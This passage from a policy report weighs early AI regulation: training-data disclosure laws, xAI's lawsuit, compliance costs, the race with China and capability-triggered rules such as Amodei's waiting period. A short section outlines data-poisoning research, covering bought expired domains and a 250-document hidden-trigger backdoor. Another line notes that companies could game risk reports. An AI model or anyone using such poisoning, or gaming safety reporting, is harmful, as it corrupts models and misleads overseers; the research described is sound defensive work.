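More companies had complied by the time enforcement began. Maynard's *EU AI Act training transparency* lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark among the models whose developers had used the official form. But the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, found in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that no company had named the websites it crawled, although the form requires this. Some, including Mistral, hadn't named their crawlers either. Website owners usually block crawlers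 by name, so they may be unable to opt out of a crawler whose name they don't know.

That gap is serious, but it exists because companies left out required information, and the AI Office has the power to correct that. A Commission official said the office intended to continue a "constructive dialogue" with developers (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Until companies supply the list of domains, nobody can tell how useful the European summaries could be.

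Blankvoort and colleagues also argue in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that if small open-source teams can publish a good summary, rich companies can too. They are probably right about filling in the form. But Apertus's developers planned from the start to be open about their data. A company that never kept proper records has much more work to do, and that work may expose it to lawsuits.

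### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, sued California three days before AB 2013 took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Its lawyers argue that the law takes the company's property without compensation, forces it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and is too vague to follow.

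In early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to suspend California's AI training data law while the case continued. To win on its trade secret claim, xAI had to show that the summary required by the law would reveal information that is valuable because competitors don't know it. The judge found this claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he complained of "generalizations and hypotheticals".

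xAI appealed. At a hearing on November 18, the judges seemed sceptical of its case and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not published a decision by November 28. The appeal is about whether to suspend the law temporarily, so a ruling for California wouldn't necessarily end the case.

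xAI's free-speech claim could affect many other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, a test that few disclosure laws would survive. Bernal applied an intermediate test, which requires the state to have a valid interest in the information. California says its interest is helping consumers choose products, and it asks for a more lenient test. If xAI won under strict scrutiny, the safety-disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois could also fall. People who think caps and licences are premature often propose transparency laws instead, so a broad victory for xAI would remove their main alternative.

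### Bills in Congress and a dispute in Britain

Two federal bills proposed going further than AB 2013. Adam Schiff, then a U.S. representative, introduced one of them, the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act, in April 2024. At least 30 days before releasing a system, a developer would have had to send the Copyright Office a detailed summary of the copyrighted works in its training data. The office would have published these notices in a public database. Schiff's bill lapsed in January 2025.

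The TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would let a copyright owner get a subpoena from a court clerk if she believed in good faith that a developer had used her work in training. The developer would then have to provide records that identified the work. If it didn't, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise, so companies would have a strong reason to keep good records.

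*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, counts a presumption like this among the major barriers to obtaining data. Biga points out that copyright still applies to what a model produces, so the law can protect creators at that stage instead. That protection helps a novelist if a chatbot reproduces her chapters, but not if a company downloads a pirated copy of her book and the chatbot never quotes it.

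In Britain, the House of Lords tried several times in 2025 to amend the Data (Use and Access) Bill to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used. Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the Lords, led the effort. The government had the amendments removed in the House of Commons and said it would deal with AI and copyright separately. The Act, passed in June 2025, instead required ministers to publish a report and an economic assessment within nine months. In that report, published in March 2026, the government gave up its earlier preference for letting companies train on any work unless the owner had opted out. It put off legislation while it gathered more evidence.

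### Whether it is too early

Uncertainty about future AI is a good reason to be careful about caps and licences, but it has little bearing on copyright. If a company copies a pirated novel, the author loses the same fee however capable the model turns out to be. Privacy is similar, although a more capable model may be more likely to piece together facts about someone. These harms have already begun, so *T* is zero in the break-even model described earlier, and a rule is worth adopting now if it would prevent more harm each year than it costs.

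Evidence is also lost while lawmakers wait. Court papers made public in 2024 showed that OpenAI had deleted two collections of books used to train GPT-3, and that the researchers who assembled them had left the company. The EU lets developers of older models leave gaps in their disclosures if the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to recover. American copyright owners generally have three years to sue, so some may lose their claims while they try to find out whether their work was used.

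Génération-NT's *Les géants de l'IA défient l'Europe en cachant leurs données d'entraînement* reports that when journalists asked why the European summaries were missing, companies cited technical complexity and said they couldn't trace every source. If they can't, that is a reason to require better records soon, because every model trained without them adds to the number whose sources can't be fully traced. Companies can keep records without publishing them, so a legislature that isn't sure how much the public should see could require the records now and decide about publication later.

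Copyright law is unsettled, which gives opponents a better argument for delay. If courts decide that training on copyrighted works is lawful, an author will gain much less from learning that a company trained on her work. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled that training by particular companies was fair use, which is lawful without permission. One of them added that training would be illegal in many other circumstances. A government could reasonably wait for higher courts to rule before setting up a costly system for tracing every work.

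Courts need facts to settle the law. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), written by an adviser to the court, called the questions about training hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. Better records might have supplied that proof, but they wouldn't have been enough, since Szpunar also thought that training wasn't the kind of use covered by the publisher's claim.

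Disclosure would remain useful in Europe even if the court eventually finds training generally lawful. European law lets companies copy works for text and data mining unless the owner has opted out, so owners would still need to know whether companies respect their opt-outs. In February 2026 the European Parliament's legal affairs committee found that opt-outs were often impractical and lacked the transparency they needed to work, according to Mondaq's *EU Committee On Legal Affairs Issues Report On Generative AI And Copyright*.

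The trade-secret objection depends on how much a company has to reveal. A rival would probably learn most from a full account of how the dataset was made, including how much of each source the company used and how it filtered the text, but neither the EU nor California requires that. A list of websites could still point competitors to good sources, and would certainly help lawyers suing the company. The fear of being sued is a separate objection from trade secrecy, though it may give a company an equally strong reason not to disclose.

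An itemised list would be a much bigger burden, because it is hard to work out who owns what. Copyright usually needs no registration, and one page may contain an article, a photograph and a song lyric with three different owners. The length of the list would be manageable. At 1,000 tokens a page, 15 trillion tokens of text would come from 15 billion web pages. If each address took up 100 bytes, all the addresses would fit in 1.5 terabytes, which an ordinary hard drive can hold. A searchable list of addresses is therefore far more practical than a list of works and owners.

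### What *Bartz v. Anthropic* brought out

Opponents can also argue that lawsuits already bring out the facts that matter. In August 2024 Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic for using their books without permission. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. He wrote that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, starting in 2021. Three months later the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books.

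Neither disclosure rule would necessarily have revealed this. An honest answer to California's question about sources should have mentioned a pirate library, but a company might have written "publicly available books". The European form covers only data used in training, so it would miss books that a company downloaded and kept but never trained on. The lawsuit was far more powerful than a form because it let the authors demand internal records and question employees under oath.

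Disclosure through the lawsuit was also slow, and it required an initial lead. The writers' complaint drew on Anthropic's public statements that it had used a well-known data set containing Books3. The much larger downloads emerged during the case, four years after they began. An author whose work was in a collection the company had not publicly named might never have had grounds to sue. Courts also let companies keep many of their records confidential, and a settlement usually ends the search for more.

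The payments covered only about 7% of the pirated copies. Many of the rest were duplicates or failed to meet the settlement's conditions, which included timely registration with the US Copyright Office. Even a very successful lawsuit therefore doesn't replace a disclosure law. The TRAIN Act would come closer to replacing one, because it would give an owner one of the most useful parts of a lawsuit without her having to bring the whole case first.

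### Dangerous data

The safety argument for disclosure does depend on capability. A weak model trained on virology papers is harmless, but a much stronger one trained on the same papers might help someone make a pathogen. The evidence for this is thin so far, since the trial with novices found no clear benefit from mid-2025 models.

Developers can reduce this risk by leaving some data out. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did poorly on that subject, but the filtering had little effect on their performance in others. Their performance on dangerous biology stayed low even after the researchers trained them on 300 million tokens of the missing material. The method isn't a complete defence, because the models could still use dangerous information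 if someone put it in the prompt. It is most useful for open-weight models, because people who download them can remove most other safeguards.

The European form wouldn't show whether a company had filtered virology papers out of its training data. It requires a description of how the company removed illegal content, but a published virology paper isn't illegal. California requires developers to say whether they cleaned or modified their data and why, which might reveal the filtering in general terms.

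A public report could also help people misuse or sabotage models. If a company named the papers it had removed, someone could use the list to train the missing knowledge back in. A list of web addresses could help someone tamper with the data. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker could buy expired domains that appeared in public data sets and replace their contents. For $60, an attacker could have altered 0.01% of the images in either of two large data sets for anyone who downloaded it afterwards.

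In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that an attacker could use about 250 planted documents to make a model produce gibberish when a hidden trigger phrase appeared, even if the model had 13 billion parameters. No summary of the training data would reveal 250 bad documents among billions, so someone would have to search the data itself to find them.

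Confidential access is safer than publication and more useful for these purposes. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let officials demand a developer's training data, but the Department of Energy would then have to guard a great deal of sensitive material. A narrower rule could require developers to tell a government testing centre which categories of dangerous biological data they had used or removed, and to keep the records for inspection.

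Current evidence on biology probably wouldn't justify forbidding companies to train on such papers, but it could justify requiring a short confidential report. For open-weight models, the report would have to come before release to be of much use.

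## What early rules cost, and who pays

A short confidential report on biological data would cost a large developer very little. If every early rule were that cheap, a mistaken one would hardly matter, and few people would call it premature. The objection that it is too early for rules depends on the claim that a rule adopted too soon does lasting damage.

Complying with early rules has fixed costs, such as lawyers and documentation, which burden small companies more than large ones. The rules can also delay some products, keep companies from making others, and stay in force after the reason for them has gone.

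The first of these is easy to calculate. If a rule costs every company $2 million a year, a start-up that spends $20 million a year loses 10% of its budget, while a company that spends $10 billion loses 0.02%. The other three are harder to measure.

### Europe's privacy law and the app market

The frontier AI laws are too new for anyone to know their lasting effects, so the best evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Since May 2018 it has restricted how organisations of all sizes, from a lone programmer to Google, use personal data. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is higher.

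*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. In the year around GDPR's start, 1.4 million apps disappeared, about 1.1 million more than usual. The number of new apps then fell by 47.2%.

The missing new apps probably matter more than the old ones that disappeared, which had only about 3% of the market. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a law that discourages them from launching apps will prevent some successes along with the failures. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the total number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps, not counting any gains from better privacy.

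A response from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google removed many of these apps itself. Google was clearing out old and low-quality apps, and more than 116,000 disappeared in one day, over a month before the law took effect. The number of apps on Apple's store didn't fall in the same way. Janßen and colleagues point out that apps asking for sensitive permissions were about twice as likely to disappear, and that the apps that left had received fewer updates. But Google's clear-out could have produced the same pattern, because Google was removing outdated apps and ones that broke its privacy rules.

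The fall in new apps is harder to explain away, because it also happened on Apple's store. But the study has no proper control group. About 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared in the year after the law took effect, compared with 38% to 50% in six countries outside the EU. The law may have affected developers everywhere, since it covers anyone who serves Europeans, or something else may have been removing apps worldwide.

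A survey of 650 German developers gives more direct evidence. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The survey missed developers who had quit. It still suggests that the law did real damage, though perhaps less than the 47% figure implies.

### Investment in start-ups

Economists have also studied the law's effect on investment, this time with a control group. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared changes in European and American deals over the same period. It estimated a 17.6% fall in weekly deals, using only four months of data from after the law took effect. The published version used data from January 2014 to April 2019 and found a 26.1% fall in monthly deals, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment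 in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was 30.3% for companies up to three years old.

This comparison could exaggerate Europe's loss. If an investor moves a deal from Berlin to Boston, the European count falls by one and the American count rises by one, so the gap grows by two. There is some evidence that American investors did pull back. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) found that in European industries that rely heavily on data, rounds with American investors and no EU participants fell by 19.2% relative to the comparison groups.

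The results also don't show whether the damage lasted. The effect was larger in the first six months than in the next six, and the data end after that year. Wagman had funding from Data Catalyst. Its institute, DCI, publicised the findings as a warning about restricting data, but acknowledged in its press release that the long-run effect was unclear.

Opponents of early AI rules can fairly cite these studies as evidence that a broad law can deter small companies and their investors. But the studies don't measure the effect of passing the law early. It might have deterred just as many developers if the EU had waited until 2023. The abstract of *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* reports much smaller effects on investment between the law's adoption and its start two years later.

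The comparison works best for AI rules that also cover small companies, such as California's AB 2013 and the EU's disclosure rule. It works poorly for SB 53's heavier duties, which exempt small companies.

### Compliance beside the cost of a training run

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) compares the cost of building a model with the estimated cost of the extra testing, documentation and quality management needed to comply. The Future Society, a non-profit, was arguing for stricter rules at the time.

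| Training compute (FLOP) | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €2.0 billion | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

These shares are small partly because the investment figures include buying the chips. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training a model at 10^25 FLOP at tens of millions of euros. At the rental price used earlier in this report, renting the chips for such a run would cost about $14 million, and €1 million in compliance costs would add roughly 8%.

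The compliance figures may also be too low. The Future Society worked from the European Parliament's negotiating draft, before any technical standards existed, and assumed a company would need five extra staff for three months to test a model at 10^24 FLOP. It didn't include the cost of protecting a model from theft. The final Act requires this protection for the largest models, and it could easily cost more than the paperwork.

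Suppose the real costs are ten times higher. A run of 10^27 FLOP, about the size of today's leading models, would cost around $1.4 billion in rented chips. Compliance at €15 million would add only about 1%, too little to make any company abandon the run. But a start-up training at 10^25 FLOP would pay about €10 million on top of $14 million for chips, which could deter it. Sacks's complaint would be serious if the rules had no size test.

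Rules for particular uses of AI can be harder on small companies. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports an estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office that bringing a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, into compliance with the AI Act would cost about $600,000, plus $100,000 a year after that. For a company that spends $2 million a year, the initial cost is about 30% of its budget. This is a strong argument for caution about such rules, but it has little to do with frontier models.

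Comparable estimates for the American state laws are scarce. If a company just over California's revenue threshold hired 20 people at $400,000 each to handle compliance, it would spend $8 million a year, an unwelcome but manageable 1.6% of its revenue.

### What a delay costs

Delay costs the largest companies far more than paperwork does. If a new model would bring in $10 billion a year, each month's delay postpones more than $800 million in sales. A queue for approval would make the wait longer, and some customers may go to a competitor in the meantime.

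In November 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the main training of a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that he called the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic alone bears the cost of its delay because the delay was voluntary. If a law made every American developer wait six weeks, none would fall behind the others. Customers would still wait longer for better models, but a careful company could lose less under a compulsory delay than under a voluntary one, so it has an honest reason to ask for regulation.

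### Who gains

Large AI companies may also have a less honest reason to support regulation. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, especially to keep out new competitors. Economists call this regulatory capture. A large AI company might willingly pay $10 million a year for audits if the same law kept five start-ups out of its market.

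The GDPR shows that a law can favour large companies even if they didn't write it. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supplied services such as advertising and analytics. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so the market became 17% more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of this effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

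A revenue threshold gives exempt start-ups an advantage over the large companies that have to comply, but it helps mid-sized companies less. A $10 million audit would take 1.7% of revenue from a company that earns $600 million and 0.02% from one that earns $60 billion. A fast-growing company probably wouldn't stay small to avoid that cost, though a struggling one might sell itself to a larger competitor.

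Large companies may also lobby for a weak federal law to replace several stricter state ones, and a size threshold doesn't prevent that. This kind of capture leaves the public with less protection than it seems to have, even though it doesn't keep anyone out of the market.

Companies can also gain from rules that apply to others. Anthropic and OpenAI both support three bills that would tighten export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. The bills would reduce Nvidia's sales and make it harder for Chinese developers to compete with the two American companies. The bills may still be good for national security, but neither company is impartial about them.

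Waiting doesn't necessarily reduce regulatory capture. A rule written now might suit the few companies that lead the industry, but if those companies keep growing, they will have more money and more lobbyists when Congress returns to the subject.

### The nuclear comparison

People who argue that regulation can freeze an industry usually cite nuclear power. American utilities had ordered more than 200 reactors by the late 1970s, then ordered no more for about three decades. They cancelled more than 100 of those orders, including every one placed after 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing in 1975, and its critics point out that the first reactor to go from application to operation under it was Vogtle 3, in Georgia, in 2023.

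Critics blame a regulator that kept adding requirements, sometimes to half-built plants, and had little reason to consider the benefits of nuclear power. If they are right, the harms of excessive caution included deaths from coal pollution that more reactors would have prevented.

Other things went wrong in the 1970s. Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, so utilities needed fewer plants, and high interest rates made slow construction very expensive. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the rise in American nuclear construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, which is meant to keep radiation in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that.

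Evidence from abroad is mixed too. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared reactor construction costs in seven countries in 2016 and found that costs rose much less in many of them than in the United States, and sometimes fell. Those countries also regulated reactors, so regulation alone can't explain the American increase, though American regulation may have been unusually costly. Other researchers dispute their data and methods.

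The dates weaken any argument from this history against early licensing. Congress required licences for private reactors in 1954, three years before the first large American nuclear power plant opened, and the industry's boom came afterwards. The growth of the rules, rather than their early start, seems to have hurt the industry.

The nuclear example is much better evidence that rules persist. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was 49 years old when Congress told it, in 2024, to rewrite its mission so that it wouldn't unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. A critic of AI licensing could reasonably fear that an agency created for a few dangerous models might keep adding requirements long after better safeguards had made them pointless.

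### The race with China

How much delay would hurt American companies also depends on how close foreign competitors are. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, many of the best of them Chinese, are about four months behind the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two Chinese models were between four and seven months behind on hacking tasks. Neither figure measures the whole gap between the United States and China, but they give a rough idea of how much time American companies could lose before losing their lead.

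| Delay | Length | Share of a four-month lead | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing before release | 30 days | 25% | 14% |
| Anthropic's training delay | 6 weeks | 35% | 20% |
| Amodei's proposed waiting period, at its longest | 90 days | 74% | 42% |
| A one-year halt | 12 months | 300% | 171% |

If Chinese companies kept their present pace, a one-year halt in America alone would let China catch up, on either figure for the gap. None of the shorter delays would be long enough on its own, but some would happen more than once.

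A 30-day test before each release shrinks the lead by 30 days in total, not 30 days per model. The company can start work on its next model during the test, so every release comes only 30 days later than it otherwise would.

Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to train its successor, according to The Business Times. If work on each generation had to wait 60 days, two generations would use up a four-month lead. That is the worst case, because developers could keep working with older models in the meantime.

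All these figures assume that Chinese companies don't slow down. If China imposed the same waiting period, the gap would stay about where it is. A law that covers every model sold in the United States wouldn't put American companies at a disadvantage at home, though it could abroad.

Chip controls could lengthen the American lead, so that a delay would use up a smaller share of it. If they extended a four-month lead to eight months, a 90-day wait would use up 37% of it instead of 74%. The November export rule might have an effect on that scale. One of the bills that Anthropic and OpenAI support would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

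But ChinaTalk warns that it estimated the rule's effect on computing power, and that the gap in what models can do is probably narrower, partly because Chinese companies can copy or steal American models. It also doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule, so lawmakers who count on those extra months to make up for a slowdown may not get them.

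## Rules written now that take effect later

Companies start paying to comply with a rule when it takes effect, which can be years after a legislature passes it. Legislators who expect to need strict AI rules at some level of capability could therefore pass them now and have them take effect only when a model reaches that level.

Holden Karnofsky set out the best-known version of this idea in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have specific safeguards ready if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that customers had no easy way to get that help. In a second paper, Karnofsky (2024) added that developers would delay a model if they needed more time to prepare.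 He thought the models of 2024 were too weak to pose catastrophic risks, and he wanted to prepare for later ones without slowing the industry unnecessarily. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in 2025.

### The parts of a trigger

A working trigger needs a measurable capability, a test for it, a required response and a person or body that has to act. Suppose a law covers any model that succeeds in at least half its attempts at The Last Ones, the UK institute's simulated attack on a company network. The law would bar the developer from releasing such a model until its safeguards stop customers from using it for attacks, and would require a government centre to check the safeguards.

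Even this fairly precise law does not specify the number of attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and a newer version in 6 of 10, so the law would seem to cover only the newer one. But a model with a true success rate of 30% has about a 15% chance of succeeding at least five times in ten, and one with a true rate of 60% has about a 17% chance of succeeding fewer than five times. With 100 attempts, each mistake would happen less than 2% of the time.

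Vague wording causes longer delays. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring companies to report serious cyber incidents. Four years later, officials still had not settled on a definition of the incidents it covers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to evaluate each frontier model before release, but would give nobody the power to act on the results. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. Even a law that takes effect later therefore requires hiring now.

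### What a dormant rule saves

The break-even example used earlier can show when a trigger is worth having. In that example, a rule costs 1 a year while in force and a law takes two years to pass. Suppose a legislature passes a dormant rule now, testing models costs 0.1 a year, and officials need six months after the danger appears to detect it and put the rule into force. The country then gets the rule a year and a half sooner than if the legislature had waited. If the danger appears in *T* years and the rule would prevent all the harm, *h* a year, the gain over waiting is

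1.5(*h* − 1) − 0.1*T*.

| Years until danger (*T*) | The trigger beats waiting if yearly harm exceeds | A rule in force from the start beats the trigger if yearly harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 15 |

So a trigger is most useful when the danger is far off, because the country pays only for tests in the meantime. If the danger is close and severe, it is better to have the rule in force beforehand. The figures are illustrative, and they depend heavily on the assumption that officials take six months to notice the danger and act. If they took two years, the trigger would have no advantage over waiting, and the country would still have paid for the tests.

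### Legal devices

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission use delegated acts to change the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or to add other indicators of capability, as algorithms and hardware improve. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, and either can extend that by three more. This process is far quicker than passing a new law, though the threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in December 2026.

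An American agency would need clear authority from Congress to do the same. The Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that agencies need such authority for decisions of great economic and political importance. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

California's SB 53 relies on compulsory review instead. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". Only the legislature can make the changes, and it doesn't have to follow the recommendations.

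A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Sunset clauses seem well suited to rules that may be premature, but their record is mixed. Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The assault weapons ban it passed in 1994 expired in 2004, though supporters still thought it necessary. An AI rule could also lapse just as models became dangerous.

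Officials cannot use a dormant power until someone makes a particular finding. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes such a power in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). Developers would start with lighter duties, including reporting confidentially to the federal government on how far they had automated their own research. If those duties failed to prevent serious threats to the public, the government could go to court to halt a system's development, internal use or release.

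The Clean Air Act shows how such a power can stall. It tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit any car pollutant it judges a danger to public health or welfare. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that this could include greenhouse gases. That December the agency emailed its finding to the White House, where officials refused to open the message because they didn't want the regulations that would follow. The EPA didn't issue a finding until December 2009, under the next president. A dormant AI law would need a deadline for the finding, and preferably an official to make it whom the White House couldn't overrule.

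### Amodei's November proposal

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the most prominent current proposal of this kind. He calls it "an early outline" of a law with five principles. Three are risk assessments, compulsory testing and audits, and evaluators inside the companies. The other two are triggers: a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to control the pace of frontier AI development.

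The speed limit would require a company with a much more capable new model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance its next frontier models, according to Diario TI, a technology news site. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and the company could use the model for safety work in the meantime. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself.

Amodei compares the 60-day wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would matter most if AI made research very fast. If a company takes six months to develop each generation of models, the wait extends that to eight months. If AI cut development to two weeks, the company could produce 26 generations a year without the wait but only about five with it.

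To control the pace, he would let the government block the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to a compute cap because it rewards companies for making models safer. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) calls the combination of testing and blocking "close to a license to train", since the government could stop a training run even without an imminent risk. This power goes well beyond Anthropic's own draft bill, which requires a foreseeable, near-term danger.

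| Part | Waiting period | Blocking power |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | "Much more capable" than earlier models | Thresholds for an agency to set |
| Test | No common measure yet | Tests for biology, hacking, loss of control and national security |
| Response | 60 to 90 days without work on later models' capabilities | No training or deployment until safeguards match |
| Who acts | The developer, with an agency able to extend the wait | The government |

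Diario TI reports that the proposal gives no values for the thresholds and leaves them to an agency such as CAISI. Leaving technical figures to experts is reasonable, but until they choose them, nobody can tell whether the law would stop any model that exists today.

"Much more capable" is also hard to define. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. If each model in a series like that were only slightly better than the last, a company might never have to wait, however much its models improved over a year. So the law would have to compare each new model with the one in use when the last waiting period ended. Amodei welcomed OpenAI's proposal to measure capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, as a step towards a common measure. But perplexity doesn't show whether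 a model can break into a network.

Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a rival plan. They want companies to agree on limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to raise those limits only after proving that the safeguards work. Parekh notes that the plan includes no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement, so no one would be bound to act on it.

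### Too weak or too strong

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model to estimate the effect of waiting periods. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had hoped in September that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two". The exact figures depend on the forecasting model's assumptions, but the explanation for the short delays is persuasive. During the wait, researchers continue working with the company's previous model, which is only slightly worse.

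The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher about Anthropic's own 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that the most dangerous stage is six generations of models away once AI starts building its successors. The 14-day waits would then add up to 12 weeks. He had earlier compared Amodei's slowdown to driving near a cliff in thick fog at 50 kilometres an hour instead of 90, and now thinks 85 would have been fairer than 50.

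Zvi Mowshowitz mostly likes the principles but doubts they would do much to constrain companies. He thinks a company could easily game a compulsory risk report, and points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework written for SB 53 and a separate policy that it treats as the real one.

Other critics think the plan goes too far. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could shut it down. He also thinks large companies with "armies of lawyers" would write the rules and shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker. His first complaint is stronger, since the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model in June with very little process, though Amodei asks for a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The law would cover only frontier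 companies, so it would not directly burden most newcomers, but those companies could still press for thresholds that their own safeguards meet.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception outside Anthropic as "chilly". Two weeks before the essay, Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argued that any heavy-handed bill would have to survive a presidential veto and that Congress should instead pass a light-touch law. A rule that takes effect later might be easier to pass than one that binds immediately, but an administration that opposes strict rules could still object to delayed ones.

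### The companies' own triggers

AI companies have been making if-then commitments since September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that 16 companies promised at a May 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, only 12 had published one.

| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic can't rule out that Claude Opus 4 has passed its threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction | Releases it with stronger security and filters |
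| February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its policy | Drops its pledge to pause |
| September 1, 2026 | OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking | Releases it with restrictions from September 3 |
| November 10, 2026 | Anthropic says it has met its threshold for faster AI research | Still "evaluating the implications" |
| November 17, 2026 | OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement | Releases it with closer monitoring |

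The 2025 case is the clearest success. Anthropic wasn't sure that Opus 4 was dangerous, but it added the stronger safeguards its policy called for. But earlier the same month, Anthropic had loosened its security standard, which no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause before anyone could test it. Its original policy committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. Under the February 2026 version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, because a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But frontier companies are usually close together, so the pledge would rarely apply. A law would remove the excuse by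 binding its competitors too, at least those in the same country.

OpenAI's trigger had more effect. In its April 2025 safety framework, the company said that a Critical model needed safeguards during development as well as before release. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that on August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter controls. The version it released to the public refuses advanced hacking requests.

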